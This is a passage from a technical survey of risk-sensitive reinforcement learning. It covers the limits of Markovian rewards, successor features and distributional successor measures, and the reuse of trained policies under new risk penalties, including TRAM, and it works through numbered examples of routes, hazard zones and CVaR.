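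Whether other risks can take this form depends on what it means for a reward to express an objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank every pair of policies in the same order as the objective. A weaker requirement, that the desired policy is optimal under the reward, can be met for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They prefer the stronger requirement because training on a complex task rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

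Skalse and Abate prove that when an objective combines several expected returns, a Markovian reward can express it only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. A Markovian reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest of several expected returns, unless the same reward always gives the lowest. It also cannot express most constraints. A constrained objective sets a minimum level for one reward, then ranks policies that miss this level by how close they come to it and those that meet it by their task reward. No single reward reproduces this ranking unless the two rewards already agree, no policy can exceed the required level, or every policy meets it.

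Economists often model risk aversion with a concave utility function f, so that each extra unit of return is worth less than the last. Suppose we want a second reward whose return is f(G) for every possible sequence of states and actions, where G is the return under the original reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, this is possible only if f has the form a + bG, which rules out exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utilities. The intuition is that a Markovian reward always has an optimal policy without memory, whereas the best plan in the earlier CVaR example depended on the first coin toss.

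This theorem does not directly cover return variance, because variance also depends on the mean, but a short argument handles that case. Under any Markovian per-step reward, a policy that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two others scores the average of the two, so if they tie, it ties with them. Suppose one policy always returns 6 and another returns 0 or 20 with equal probability. With a variance weight of 0.04, both score 6, the second because 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 6. The coin-tossing policy has a mean of 8 and a variance of 54, so it scores only 5.84, and no such reward can rank it below two policies that tie.

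Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a transformed return may be expressible in a particular environment, because many sequences of states are impossible there. If the states form a tree, for example, only one path leads to each final state, so a designer can attach any number to that path. But constructing this reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in another one.

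Another solution is to add memory. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a trend towards *reward machines*, whose finite set of internal states lets the reward depend on what happened earlier. For CVaR, adding the running total of reward to the state has a similar effect, but the reward still contains a threshold y whose best value differs between policies.

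### When the penalty depends on the policy

Many of the occupancy-based risks that Zhang and colleagues propose are nonlinear in d. Calculus provides a local substitute. If the occupancy measure changes slightly from d to d′, the risk changes by approximately

Σ (d′(s, a) − d(s, a)) × ∂ρ/∂d(s, a)

This is linear in d′, so the risk acts like a per-step reward of −∂ρ/∂d(s, a), or −∇ρ(d) for short. The agent's total reward, including the task reward, is r(s, a) − c(1 − γ) ∂ρ/∂d(s, a). Because the derivative is taken at d, it generally changes when the policy does. The derivatives are as follows.

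- For the logarithmic barrier −log(τ − exposure), the derivative is 1/(τ − exposure) in the zone and zero elsewhere. With τ = 0.5, the charge per step in the zone is proportional to 2 when exposure is zero, 5 when it is 0.3 and 100 when it is 0.49.
- For exposure to the worst of several zones, the charge applies only in the zone where the policy currently spends the most time. If training reduces the time spent there, the charge may move to another zone.
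- For per-step variance, the derivative is r² − 2r̄r, where r̄ is the policy's mean reward. Mean-variance policy iteration uses exactly this penalty, with y in place of r̄, which is why its altered reward could not be copied between runs.
- For KL divergence, the derivative is log(d/d̄) plus a constant that makes no difference. An action that the policy takes twice as often as the reference carries a charge proportional to 0.69, and one that it takes half as often earns a bonus of the same size.

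Reusing one of these rewards unchanged in another training run can produce the wrong policy. Suppose the robot chooses between route A, with a return of 10 and an exposure of 0.3, and route C, with a return of 7 and no exposure. The objective is J + log(0.2 − exposure), where J is the expected return. The best policy takes A a third of the time, which gives an average exposure of 0.1. The table shows what happens if the designer calculates the penalty from one policy and then keeps it fixed during training.

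| Exposure of the policy behind the charge | Charge per unit of exposure | Score of A | Score of C | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.5 | 7 | Always A |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| 0.15 | 20 | 4 | 7 | Always C |

A penalty taken from a policy that never entered the zone is too low for the next run, so the policy trained in that run always takes A and exceeds the ceiling of 0.2. Even the penalty from the best policy only produces a tie, much as the correct multiplier does for a constraint.

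Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove that for some convex functions of d, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. The reason is the same as for constraints: some of these objectives can only be optimised by acting at random. They solve the problem with a sequence of rewards:

1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies so far, and calculate the reward from the derivative at that average.
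2. Train a new policy on this reward with any standard algorithm.
3. Repeat, and at the end choose one of the policies at random for each episode.

In the example with routes A and C, starting from C gives a charge of 5, so the next policy takes A. The average exposure is then 0.15 and the charge is 20, so the third policy takes C. The average exposure of these three policies is 0.1, which is the best value. In general, if ρ is convex and its derivatives are bounded, the gap from the best score shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K over K rounds. A barrier has bounded derivatives only if the policies stay away from the ceiling. Per-step variance is not convex in d, so the guarantee does not cover it.

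The method also has to estimate each new policy's occupancy measure. Zahavy and colleagues suggest learning the environment's transition probabilities from the episodes of all earlier policies, then using this model to calculate each new policy's occupancy measure. The same model can serve many policies because the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy.

### Comparing and auditing policies

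Defining risk by behaviour lets an auditor compare policies from different training runs on the same scale. The auditor doesn't need the training code or data, and can just run each policy and record where it goes. One definition can also cover many tasks, since "stay out of lava 99% of the time" means the same thing whatever the agent's goal. Return variance and CVaR are less convenient for comparisons, because the auditor must first choose one reward function and apply it to every policy. Otherwise a policy could appear ten times riskier by CVaR merely because its designers used larger rewards.

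These scores describe behaviour only under the conditions of the test. Suppose two policies take route C whenever it is clear, which keeps both out of the hazard zone, but only the first was trained with a penalty for entering the zone. One day in ten, an obstacle blocks route C. The first policy waits for it to move, while the second takes route A and spends 30% of its time in the zone. Average exposure across all days is therefore 0 for the first policy and 0.03 for the second. Tests on clear days would not reveal this difference, because the policies act differently only when route C is blocked. An auditor who knew how each policy was trained would have a reason to test the second with the route blocked.

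Skalse and Abate warn that imperfect simulators can lead designers to underestimate risk. They suggest telling the agent to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could quickly enter one. They call such instructions *modal* because the instructions concern what could happen as well as what does. For any single environment, some per-step reward expresses such an instruction. But except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses it in every environment, because the environment's dynamics determine which states can quickly lead to unsafe ones. A designer can therefore reuse the instruction in a new environment, but has to work out the reward again.

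## What must be kept from training to judge a policy under a new reward or risk term?

Anyone who can run an old policy again can score it under any new reward or definition of risk. But new runs may be slow or dangerous, and a robot that compares several old policies before every action has no time to test them. The alternative is to store a summary of each policy's behaviour during training and calculate the new score from that. The contents of the summary determine which scores can be calculated. For example, a stored expected return isn't enough to calculate the variance, or what the policy would earn under a different reward.

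All the summaries described here depend on the environment's dynamics as well as the policy, so a change in the dynamics means estimating them again.

### Successor features

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed storing how often a policy is expected to visit each state, separately from the reward for being there. In 2017 André Barreto and colleagues applied the idea to *features*, which are numbers that describe what happens at each step. Suppose a courier robot has two features. The first, φ₁, is 1 when the robot delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise. The second, φ₂, is 1 when it crosses a yard and 0 otherwise. If the task pays w₁ for each parcel and w₂ for each crossing, the reward at each step is

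r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, or wᵀφ for short

The *successor features* of a policy, ψ, are the expected sums of these features over the rest of the episode, usually with discounting. The policy's expected return is then wᵀψ. If the robot delivers 5 parcels and crosses the yard twice in an average episode, ψ = (5, 2). At 1 point per parcel, its expected return is 5. If the operators later deduct 1 point per crossing, they can calculate the new expected return, 5 − 2 = 3, without running the robot.

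Successor features can also handle some new risk terms. If one feature is 1 at each step in a hazard zone, its discounted sum multiplied by (1 − γ) is the policy's exposure to that zone, so a penalty on exposure changes one entry of w. This works only if the features describe the hazard. If a new map marks only the northern half of the yard as dangerous, the stored average of two crossings doesn't show how many were in that half.

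### Choosing among old policies

Barreto and colleagues combined successor features with *generalised policy improvement*. In each state, for each action and each stored policy, the agent calculates the expected return from taking that action now and following that policy afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest result.

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. One source policy always turns left, and the other always turns right. A new reward gives 3 for turning left in the first room, 2 for turning right in the second, and 0 for the other turns, so the source policies score 3 and 2. In the first room, turning left and then following the always-right policy has a value of 3 + 2 = 5, the highest available, so the robot turns left. It then turns right in the second room and scores 5 in total, more than either source policy.

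If the stored values are exact, this procedure never has a lower expected return than the best source policy. That guarantee does not cover risk, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest expected return may take one risky action after another.

### Adding the covariance

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, extended both ideas to entropic utility, the objective that passes the return through an exponential. They store the covariance matrix Σ of the summed features alongside ψ. The variance of the return under any weights w is then wᵀΣw, and the approximate entropic utility is

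wᵀψ + (β/2) wᵀΣw

A negative β penalises variance, as before.

Suppose the courier's number of parcels has a variance of 4, its number of crossings has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. With β = −0.5, the score is the mean minus a quarter of the variance. The last column shows the score of a second policy that avoids the yard and delivers 4 parcels on average, with a variance of 1.

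| Points per parcel, per crossing | Mean | Variance | Score | Score of the policy that avoids the yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 1, 1 | 7 | 5 | 5.75 | 3.75 |
| 1, −1 | 3 | 5 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 2, −2 | 6 | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| 5, 0 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 13.75 |

The same four stored numbers (two means and two variances) give every score for the first policy. The first and last rows differ only in the scale of the reward, but the better policy changes because β was not rescaled to match, as any variance weight must be.

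The covariance between features matters too. Suppose that on busy days the robot delivers more parcels and also crosses the yard more often, with a covariance of 1.5. If both features earn a point, their variations add up, so including the covariance raises the variance from 5 to 8 and lowers the score from 5.75 to 5. If crossings cost a point instead, the variations partly cancel, so the variance falls to 2 and the score rises from 1.75 to 2.5. The full covariance matrix is therefore worth keeping, but it grows quickly with the number of features. With 100 features, ψ has 100 entries for each state and action, while Σ has 5,050 distinct ones.

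### Why the old policies need a risk-averse evaluation

Gimelfarb and colleagues show that training the source policies to avoid risk is not enough if they are then reused in the ordinary way. Their example is a grid with uncertain movement and two types of trap, X and Y. Entering a trap ends the episode with a fixed penalty. In one source task the penalty is 20 for both types, and in the other it is zero for both. In the new task it is 20 for X and zero for Y. The source policies are optimal for their own tasks at β = −0.1, so the first takes a safe route and the second a hazardous one.

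The agent combined parts of both policies and took the best risk-averse route when it compared them by their entropic utility on the new task, but not when it compared them by expected return. Gimelfarb and colleagues also ran each of the two resulting policies 5,000 times to compare their distributions of returns.

Comparing expected returns can lead to the wrong choice under a risk-averse objective. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 points but has a 5% chance of ending in a trap that loses 20 points. The expected loss from the trap is 1 point, so an agent that compares expected returns takes the shortcut. A risk-averse agent with β = −0.1 treats the chance of the trap as equivalent to a certain loss of 2.77 points, so it takes the longer route. A source policy that would have avoided the shortcut doesn't help, because the new agent uses it only to predict what happens after each action and makes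 the choice itself.

With a risk-averse evaluation, the improvement guarantee returns. Suppose every estimate of a source policy's entropic utility is within ε of the true value. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that, with n steps remaining, the new policy's utility is at least that of the best source policy minus 2nε. With exact estimates, the new policy is never worse than any of the old ones. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode:

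1. At the last step, the agent picks the best action on offer, so it does at least as well as every source policy.
2. At the step before, it picks an action on the assumption that it will follow a source policy afterwards. In fact it will do at least as well as that policy.
3. Entropic utility never falls when the future improves in some cases and worsens in none, so the actual utility is at least as high as the estimate. The same argument then applies to each earlier step.

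This argument holds only if the risk measure can be calculated one step at a time. According to Gimelfarb and colleagues, entropic utility is the only utility function that has this property, meets a few other reasonable conditions, and keeps an agent's plans consistent over time.

The guarantee is weaker for the score the method actually calculates, because ε must include the error from replacing entropic utility with mean and variance. That error can be large. For route B at β = −0.08, it was about 3.5, which would allow a shortfall of about 70 with ten steps remaining.

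A second theorem shows that the new policy can fall below the best possible one by at most 2n(δ + ε), where δ is the largest difference in reward at any single step between the new task and the most similar source task. In the grid with traps, δ is 20, because each source task gives one type of trap the wrong penalty. Even with one step left, the bound allows a loss of 40, twice the penalty for a trap. The agent still found the best route, so the actual loss can be far below the bound, but the bound guarantees little when a new penalty is large.

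### Tests on new tasks

The first full test used a grid of four rooms containing three classes of object. Every 20,000 steps, Gimelfarb and colleagues drew a new reward for each class at random between −1 and 1, creating 128 tasks. Some squares held traps that had a small probability of going off at each moment, which brought a penalty and ended the episode. They compared their method at β = −2 with ordinary successor features and an older policy-reuse algorithm in 30 independent runs.

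The risk-aware method generally earned less than ordinary successor features, because it avoided the objects near the traps, but it earned far more than the older algorithm. Its failures per task gradually fell over the 128 tasks, while those of ordinary successor features rose slightly. A risk-sensitive version of the older algorithm also learned to avoid the traps, but failed slightly more often. The risk-aware method trained a new policy on each task while updating the stored summaries, so this test is stronger evidence that old policies help an agent learn than that frozen ones can be reused.

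A second test came closer to that. A simulated robot arm, Reacher, was trained to reach four target positions and then tested on eight new ones. Random noise disturbed its movements, and certain regions, most of them surrounding test targets, gave negative rewards at random.

A neural network cannot easily learn Σ for such a task. The usual update for Σ depends on the errors in the estimate of ψ, so mistakes in ψ carry over into Σ, and using the same observations for both brings back the double-sampling problem. The experimenters instead learned a histogram of each feature's summed value and calculated the variances from the histograms. They treated the features as independent, which leaves out the covariances that changed the courier's scores.

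Across ten runs on the test targets, the risk-aware method failed considerably less often than the same method without the variance term. It learned to hold the arm near the target but outside the dangerous region. It also earned much more reward than agents that received the target position as an input but did not use successor features. Those agents failed less often late in training, partly because they never learned to reach some of the targets.

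In both tests the hazards stayed in the same places throughout, so the experiments show that a policy can account for a known kind of risk when its goal changes. They don't show what happens when the goal stays the same and someone specifies a new hazard, which is the problem TRAM addresses.

### Why CVaR does not fit

Gimelfarb and colleagues say that CVaR would be difficult to add to their method because it depends on percentiles of the return and has no expansion into terms like the mean and variance. The earlier routes B and D show that the mean and variance are not enough to calculate CVaR. Both routes have the same mean and variance, but at α = 0.1 the CVaR of B is −20 and that of D is 7.2. Assuming a normal distribution would give −7.3 for each, which is much too optimistic for B and much too pessimistic for D.

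*Distributional reinforcement learning* supplies the missing information by learning the whole distribution of returns from each state. It uses a version of the Bellman equation in which the return from a state has the same distribution as the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Some methods, such as Luo and Delage's, store quantiles of this distribution, while others store the probability of each value on a fixed grid.

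A grid can add false variance to the return distribution, which matters for risk. Suppose the grid points are 0, 5 and 10, and a state leads to a certain return of 9. The algorithm must split the probability between neighbouring grid points, assigning 0.2 to 5 and 0.8 to 10. The mean is still 9, but the variance is 4 when it should be zero. A finer grid reduces the error.

An analyst can compute the variance, entropic utility or CVaR at any level from a learned return distribution. But the distribution applies to only one reward function. Suppose the courier earns 1 point for each parcel and loses 1 for each crossing of the yard. It scores 10 if it delivers 10 parcels without crossing the yard, and also if it delivers 12 and crosses twice. If the penalty for a crossing rises to 5, the first episode still scores 10 but the second scores 2. The stored distribution records both as 10, so an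 analyst cannot compute the new CVaR from it.

### The distributional successor measure

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) proposes a summary that can be used to judge a policy under both a new reward and a new risk measure. It builds on the *successor measure*, which is the occupancy measure without the actions, but keeps episodes separate instead of pooling them.

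Each episode has its own distribution of discounted time across the states. Episodes differ because of chance and the policy's random choices, so there is also a probability distribution over these distributions, which Wiltzer and colleagues call the *distributional successor measure*. Given a reward for each state, each distribution of time determines one return, so the measure gives the probability of every return.

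One illustration is a T-shaped maze in which a robot walks up the stem to a fork, then turns back with probability 1/6, right with probability 1/2 and left with probability 1/3. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the walk to the fork takes 40% of discounted time, with the rest spent wherever the robot goes next. The policy can then be judged under two rewards that nobody specified during training. Reward 1 gives 1 point per step in the right arm and −1 in the left. Reward 2 gives −1 per step in the stem and 1 in either arm. To get each return, multiply the share of discounted time spent in each part of the maze by the reward per step there, add the results, and divide by 1 − γ.

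| Episode | Probability | Stem, right arm, left arm | Return, reward 1 | Return, reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns back | 1/6 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | −10 |
| Turns right | 1/2 | 40%, 60%, 0% | 6 | 2 |
| Turns left | 1/3 | 40%, 0%, 60% | −6 | 2 |
| Expected return | | | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 1/3 | | | −6 | −4 |

The ordinary successor measure of this policy is 50% in the stem, 30% in the right arm and 20% in the left. This gives the correct expected returns, but a policy that divides its time in exactly these proportions in every episode has the same successor measure. Under reward 1, that second policy always returns 1, so its CVaR is 1, while the original policy's is −6.

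Keeping episodes apart also shows how often a policy enters a hazard zone at all, which its exposure does not.

### Learning the two levels

In a large environment, the possible divisions of time are far too many to list, so Wiltzer and colleagues approximate them with a fixed number of generative models. Each one produces sample states from one possible future. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Observe the policy move from a state x to a state x′.
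2. Build a target for each future from x. A fraction 1 − γ of its samples are x itself, and the rest come from one of the models' predictions at x′.
3. Measure how far apart each pair of futures is by comparing their sample states.
4. Use these distances to compare the whole set of predictions at x with the whole set of targets, and adjust the models to bring the two sets closer.

None of these steps uses a reward. In practice, training was more stable when the algorithm used a lookahead of several steps and drew about 80% of the samples from its own predictions and the rest from observed states.

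The last step makes the models differ from one another. Wiltzer and colleagues also trained a set of similar models independently, and each learned roughly the same average future. They compared the two methods in a windy two-dimensional world, where gusts push the agent towards a corner. Only the new method separated futures ending in different corners.

They then tested the models on a simulated pendulum, using four rewards not seen in training. The predicted return distributions were much closer to the true ones than those of three alternatives. One alternative learned the probabilities of single steps and simulated whole episodes from them. These probabilities contain all the information needed in principle, but small errors accumulated over long episodes, and the method did badly. The independent models did about as well as assuming that every episode returned the true mean.

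The most relevant test for choosing a safe policy was in the windy world. Wiltzer and colleagues trained the models for two policies and used them to rank the policies under two new rewards, by expected return and by CVaR at α = 0.4. All four rankings agreed with direct simulation. Under one reward, the first policy had the higher expected return and the second had the higher CVaR, a disagreement that could not have been found from the ordinary successor measure alone. However, four rankings is a small sample, and guessing would get them all right one time in sixteen.

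The method requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state. If a region gives random rewards, the time spent there does not determine the return. This requirement excludes many of the tests described earlier, in which the danger is noise added to the reward in one place. The designer can avoid the problem by including the random outcome in the state, but has to do so before training the models. Each policy also needs its own set of models.

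The table compares what each summary makes it possible to calculate for one policy without running it again.

| What is kept | New risk measure, old reward | Expected return, new reward | Variance, new reward | CVaR, new reward | Exposure to a new hazard zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | No | No | No | No | No |
| Return distribution | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Successor features | No | If linear in the features | No | No | If the features describe the zone |
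| Successor features and covariance | Variance only | If linear in the features | If linear in the features | No | If the features describe the zone |
| Successor measure | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Distributional successor measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Judging a policy and finding a better one

A summary that scores every stored policy correctly may not help find a good one. If the robot's operators kept only routes A and B, the distributional successor measure can give the CVaR of each under a new reward, but it has no information about route C.

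Generalised policy improvement can produce new behaviour by switching between policies, but its guarantee does not extend to CVaR of the whole return. Suppose an agent has an even chance of losing 20 points at the start. If it loses them, it chooses between no further change and a gamble that adds 10 points or subtracts 2 with equal probability. If it doesn't, the episode ends with a return of 0. One source policy always declines the gamble, so its CVaR at α = 0.5 is −20. The other always accepts, so the worst half of its episodes return −10 or −22 with equal probability, and its CVaR is −16.

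Now suppose the agent compares the two policies by their CVaR when it reaches the choice. The certain 0 has a CVaR of 0 and the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the agent declines. Its overall CVaR is then −20, which is worse than that of one of its source policies, even though every number it used was exact. The error arises because an agent that reaches the choice is already in the worst half of episodes. It should now maximise the average over both outcomes of the gamble, but comparing by CVaR counts only the worst half of them.

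Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, draw the distinction between judging and finding directly. They argue that the distributional successor measure suits the evaluation of a particular policy but does not transfer to arbitrary new tasks. Their alternative learns from a dataset of past behaviour that may come from many policies. One model learns which totals of the features are achievable from each state, and a second learns which action leads towards a given total. When a new reward arrives, the method does the following:

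1. It estimates w by fitting observed rewards to the features.
2. It searches for the total ψ with the highest wᵀψ, among those that are likely enough according to the first model.
3. It takes the action that the second model recommends for that total.

This can combine parts of different recorded episodes into behaviour that no single policy followed. However, to find policies for new rewards this way, Zhu and colleagues assume an environment without randomness, which excludes most of what return variance and CVaR measure. Where chance plays a part, the search could not distinguish a good choice from good luck. For example, it would find the return of 14 on route B and choose that route over A's certain 10, ignoring B's other possible return of −20.

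### No single policy for every CVaR level

Users may also want to change the level of caution without retraining. Judging an existing policy at a new level is easy, because its return distribution determines its CVaR at every α. A single trained policy that could also behave optimally at every α would be convenient. The decomposition that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, which adds the current risk level to the state, seemed to make this possible. The user would set the initial level, and the policy would choose each action from the state and the current level.

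Godbout and Durand prove that such a policy does not always exist, because the current level does not retain enough information about the level at which the episode started. The current level is the share of episodes passing through a state that belong to the worst fraction α of all episodes, and different values of α can give the same share.

In the counterexample from Hau and colleagues, state 2 always returns 10, while state 1 offers a choice between a safe 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise wins 100.

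- At α = 0.3, the safe action is best, with a CVaR of 0 compared with −30 for the gamble. The worst 30% of all episodes then come entirely from state 1. Half of all episodes pass through state 1, so the level there is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.
- At α = 0.8, the gamble is best, with a CVaR of 6.25 compared with 3.75. The worst 80% of all episodes consist of the 20% that lose 50, the 50% from state 2, and another 10% that win 100. State 1 accounts for 30% of all episodes in this group, so the level there is again 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

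A policy whose only input is "state 1, level 0.6" does not have enough information to choose between a safe action and a risky one. Godbout and Durand's proof uses an example with three actions in one state. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in that state, but each starting level requires a different action.

Their proof covers deterministic policies that receive only the state and the current level of caution. One can still train a separate policy for each level, and they recommend training for specific risk profiles. A policy that also received the original α could avoid the conflict, but it would have to learn a separate rule for each starting level. Someone who expects to change α later should therefore keep several policies trained at different levels.

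### Searching a family of policies

Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, try to find policies for new objectives, called general utilities, without retraining. A general utility is any differentiable function of the occupancy measure. These include ordinary expected return, as well as penalties on hazard exposure, per-step variance and many measures of distance from a reference policy.

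They build on *forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. This method learns a family of policies from recorded behaviour without rewards, and labels each policy with a short list of numbers, z. One learned function turns any reward into a label, and the policy with that label is meant to be optimal for it. Another predicts which states each policy will visit. With unlimited capacity and exact training, the method gives an optimal policy for every ordinary reward.

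General utilities can require more, because the best policy may have to act at random. In the earlier barrier problem, for example, it took route A a third of the time and route C otherwise. The original method may learn only policies that never randomise, since these are enough for ordinary rewards.

The soft version adds a bonus for the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. With this bonus, any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the policy's probability of taking it. In the barrier problem, a policy that takes route A a third of the time and route C two thirds of the time is optimal for rewards of log(1/3) = −1.10 for A and log(2/3) = −0.41 for C. It scores 0 with the bonus included, the maximum, while always taking A scores −1.10 and always taking C scores −0.41.

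Bagatella and colleagues use this to prove that, for any general utility, the family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one. If the best policy never takes some action, mixing in a small amount of random behaviour gives a policy in the family with almost the same score. They note that the theorem proves only that a good policy exists. To find one, their method samples many labels, predicts the occupancy measure of each label's policy, calculates the objective and keeps the policy that scores highest.

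The first test of the method used a simple environment where the agent picks a point in a plane and stays there. The search covered 1,024 labels for each objective. The table gives average scores over three seeds for four of the seven objectives. Both versions used a separate generative model to predict occupancies.

| Objective | Original method | Soft method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
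| Explore as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Constrained task | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust task | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The result on the constrained task is the most relevant to risk but also the least certain, with a 95% interval of ±0.52. Without the separate generative model, the soft method scored 0.00 there too, so a suitable family of policies was not enough without accurate predictions of where each policy goes.

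Bagatella and colleagues then tested the soft method in more complex simulated environments, including a walking robot and a four-legged one. It explored more widely than the original method, and it imitated both random and deterministic experts more closely when the comparison included actions as well as states. On the walking robot, its divergence from a deterministic expert was 1.53, compared with 9.43 for the original method. This suggests that the soft method could keep a policy close to a reference chosen after training. None of these environments included a constrained task, so the evidence for safety limits comes only from the simple environment.

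The theorem also assumes perfect training and labels of unlimited length, so a practical system contains a narrower range of policies. Because a general utility depends only on the occupancy measure, the method cannot optimise the variance or CVaR of the return unless the state includes the reward accumulated so far. A designer who expects to need those measures has to add the accumulated reward to the state before training.

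## Can a new risk term be imposed on trained policies without retraining?

A stored summary lets someone score an old policy under a new definition of risk, but a robot still has to turn those scores into actions. TRAM (test-time risk adaptation with mixture of agents), which Chehade and colleagues first posted in 2024 and have since revised, does this with a library of frozen policies. Other methods prepare for a change by training one policy for a range of limits or risk levels.

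### How TRAM chooses an action

The source policies are *risk-neutral*, which means that the designers trained each one to maximise expected return on its own task, with no risk penalty. When a new risk definition arrives, TRAM applies generalised policy improvement with a penalty for each source policy's risk:

1. Estimate the occupancy measure d of each source policy j in the target environment, calculate its risk ρ(dⱼ), and store this number.
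2. In the current state s, estimate Qⱼ(s, a), the expected return on the new task from taking action a and then following policy j, for every action and source policy.
3. Calculate the score Qⱼ(s, a) − cρ(dⱼ).
4. Take the action with the highest score, and return to step 2 in the next state.

Suppose routes A and C from the earlier example start at the same fork. Route A leads to the edge of the hazard zone and then across it, with a return of 10 and an exposure of 0.3. Route C avoids the zone and returns 7. A robot at the edge can still turn back to the fork, which lowers its return by 1 point. The library contains policy A, which always heads for the zone and crosses it, and policy C, which takes route C from the fork and turns back from the edge. With c = 15, the penalty is 4.5 for policy A and zero for policy C.

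| State | Action | Value, then following A | Score | Value, then following C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Head for the zone | 10 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Fork | Take route C | 7 | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Edge | Cross the zone | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Edge | Turn back | 9 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

At the fork, route C has the highest score, 7, so the robot takes it. Without the penalty it would have headed for the zone, so the new hazard map has changed its behaviour without retraining.

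### When the penalty misses the hazard

Suppose an unexpected gust blows the robot to the edge. The highest score there is 10, for crossing and then following policy C, so the robot crosses. This is a mistake, because a penalty of 4.5 for crossing would reduce that score to 5.5, which is less than the 6 for turning back.

The mistake happens because the penalty depends only on the source policy, and is the same for every state and action. Policy C never crosses the zone, so its stored risk is zero, and an action that departs from policy C carries no penalty either. The penalty can change which source policy scores highest, but not which action scores highest under a given policy. If the library contains only one policy, c has no effect.

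A small change to policy C makes the problem worse. Suppose its original task rewarded crossing the zone almost as much as taking route C. From the fork, policy C would still take route C, but from the edge it would cross the zone instead of losing a point by turning back. Its stored risk is still zero because it never reaches the edge. But heading for the zone and then following policy C now has a value and a score of 10, so the robot takes route A at every penalty weight. Discarding policy A with the optional risk screen doesn't help, because the robot then has an exposure of 0.3 even though the only policy left in its library has none.

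Switching between policies can create new risks too. If one policy passes a hole on the left and another passes it on the right, a robot that changes from one to the other may fall in.

### What the bounds guarantee

Chehade and colleagues prove two bounds on how much TRAM can lose. They assume exact values and risks, the same dynamics in every task, and source policies that are optimal for their own tasks from every state. They also assume that a change of x in the occupancy measure, summed over all states and actions, changes the risk by at most Lx. For each source policy j, let Cⱼ be the expected discounted difference between its original reward and the new one, added up along the paths of both policy j and the best policy for the new task. Then, compared with that best policy:

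- TRAM's expected return is lower by at most min Cⱼ + 2Lc.
- TRAM's risk-adjusted score is lower by at most min Cⱼ + 4Lc.

The constants come from a worst case. Two occupancy measures can differ by at most 2 in total, so two risks can differ by at most 2L. The penalties can therefore favour one source policy over another by up to 2Lc, which may reduce reward by as much. The second bound adds another 2Lc for the largest possible difference in risk between TRAM's behaviour and the best policy.

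For exposure, L is ½, because moving a share x of the time into the zone changes the occupancy measure by 2x. With c = 15, the penalty terms are 15 and 30, both larger than any return in the example. The proof also contains a tighter bound on lost reward, which replaces 2L with the gap between policy j's risk and the lowest risk in the library. If policy A's original task had the same reward as the new one, its C is zero and the tighter bound is 15 × 0.3 = 4.5, compared with an actual loss of 3.

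The "best policy" in both bounds is the one that ignores risk, which in the example is policy A, with a risk-adjusted score of 5.5. TRAM beats that score with a 7 when it takes route C, but only ties it when the altered policy C leads it across the zone. Both outcomes satisfy the bounds, so the bounds don't rule out a case in which the penalty fails completely. They also don't guarantee that the robot stays within a limit δ.

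The bounds also get weaker as c rises, so users who care most about risk get the weakest guarantee. For a logarithmic barrier, L can reach 100 when exposure is within 0.01 of the ceiling, and the combined behaviour may exceed the ceiling even if no source policy does. If every score is within η of its true value, estimation errors add a term of 2γη/(1 − γ) to the loss, which is 198η at γ = 0.99.

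### Stitching mismatch

The risk that matters is that of the combined behaviour, which Chehade and colleagues call *stitched* because it joins pieces of several policies. To relate it to the stored risks, they choose a weight ωⱼ for each source policy, with the weights adding up to 1, and average the sources' occupancy measures. The *stitching mismatch* ε is the total difference between this average and the occupancy measure of the stitched policy. If ρ is convex, then

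risk of the stitched policy ≤ Σ ωⱼρ(dⱼ) + Lε

A natural choice is to weight each source policy by the share of time TRAM selects it. In the altered example, TRAM selects policy C at both states, so C has a weight of 1. But the robot takes route A while policy C takes route C. They share no state-action pairs, so ε is 2 and the bound is 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, whereas the true exposure is 0.3. Putting all the weight on policy A gives an ε of zero and a bound equal to the true exposure. A large mismatch for one set of weights therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour lies outside the range of the source policies.

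The inequality does not cover per-step variance, which is not convex in the occupancy measure. The inequality's main practical limitation is that estimating ε requires running the stitched policy, and the same episodes provide a direct measurement of the policy's risk. The mismatch can help explain why the measured risk differs from the stored risks, but it can't be used to predict the risk before the policy runs.

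### Is it better to train the sources without a risk penalty?

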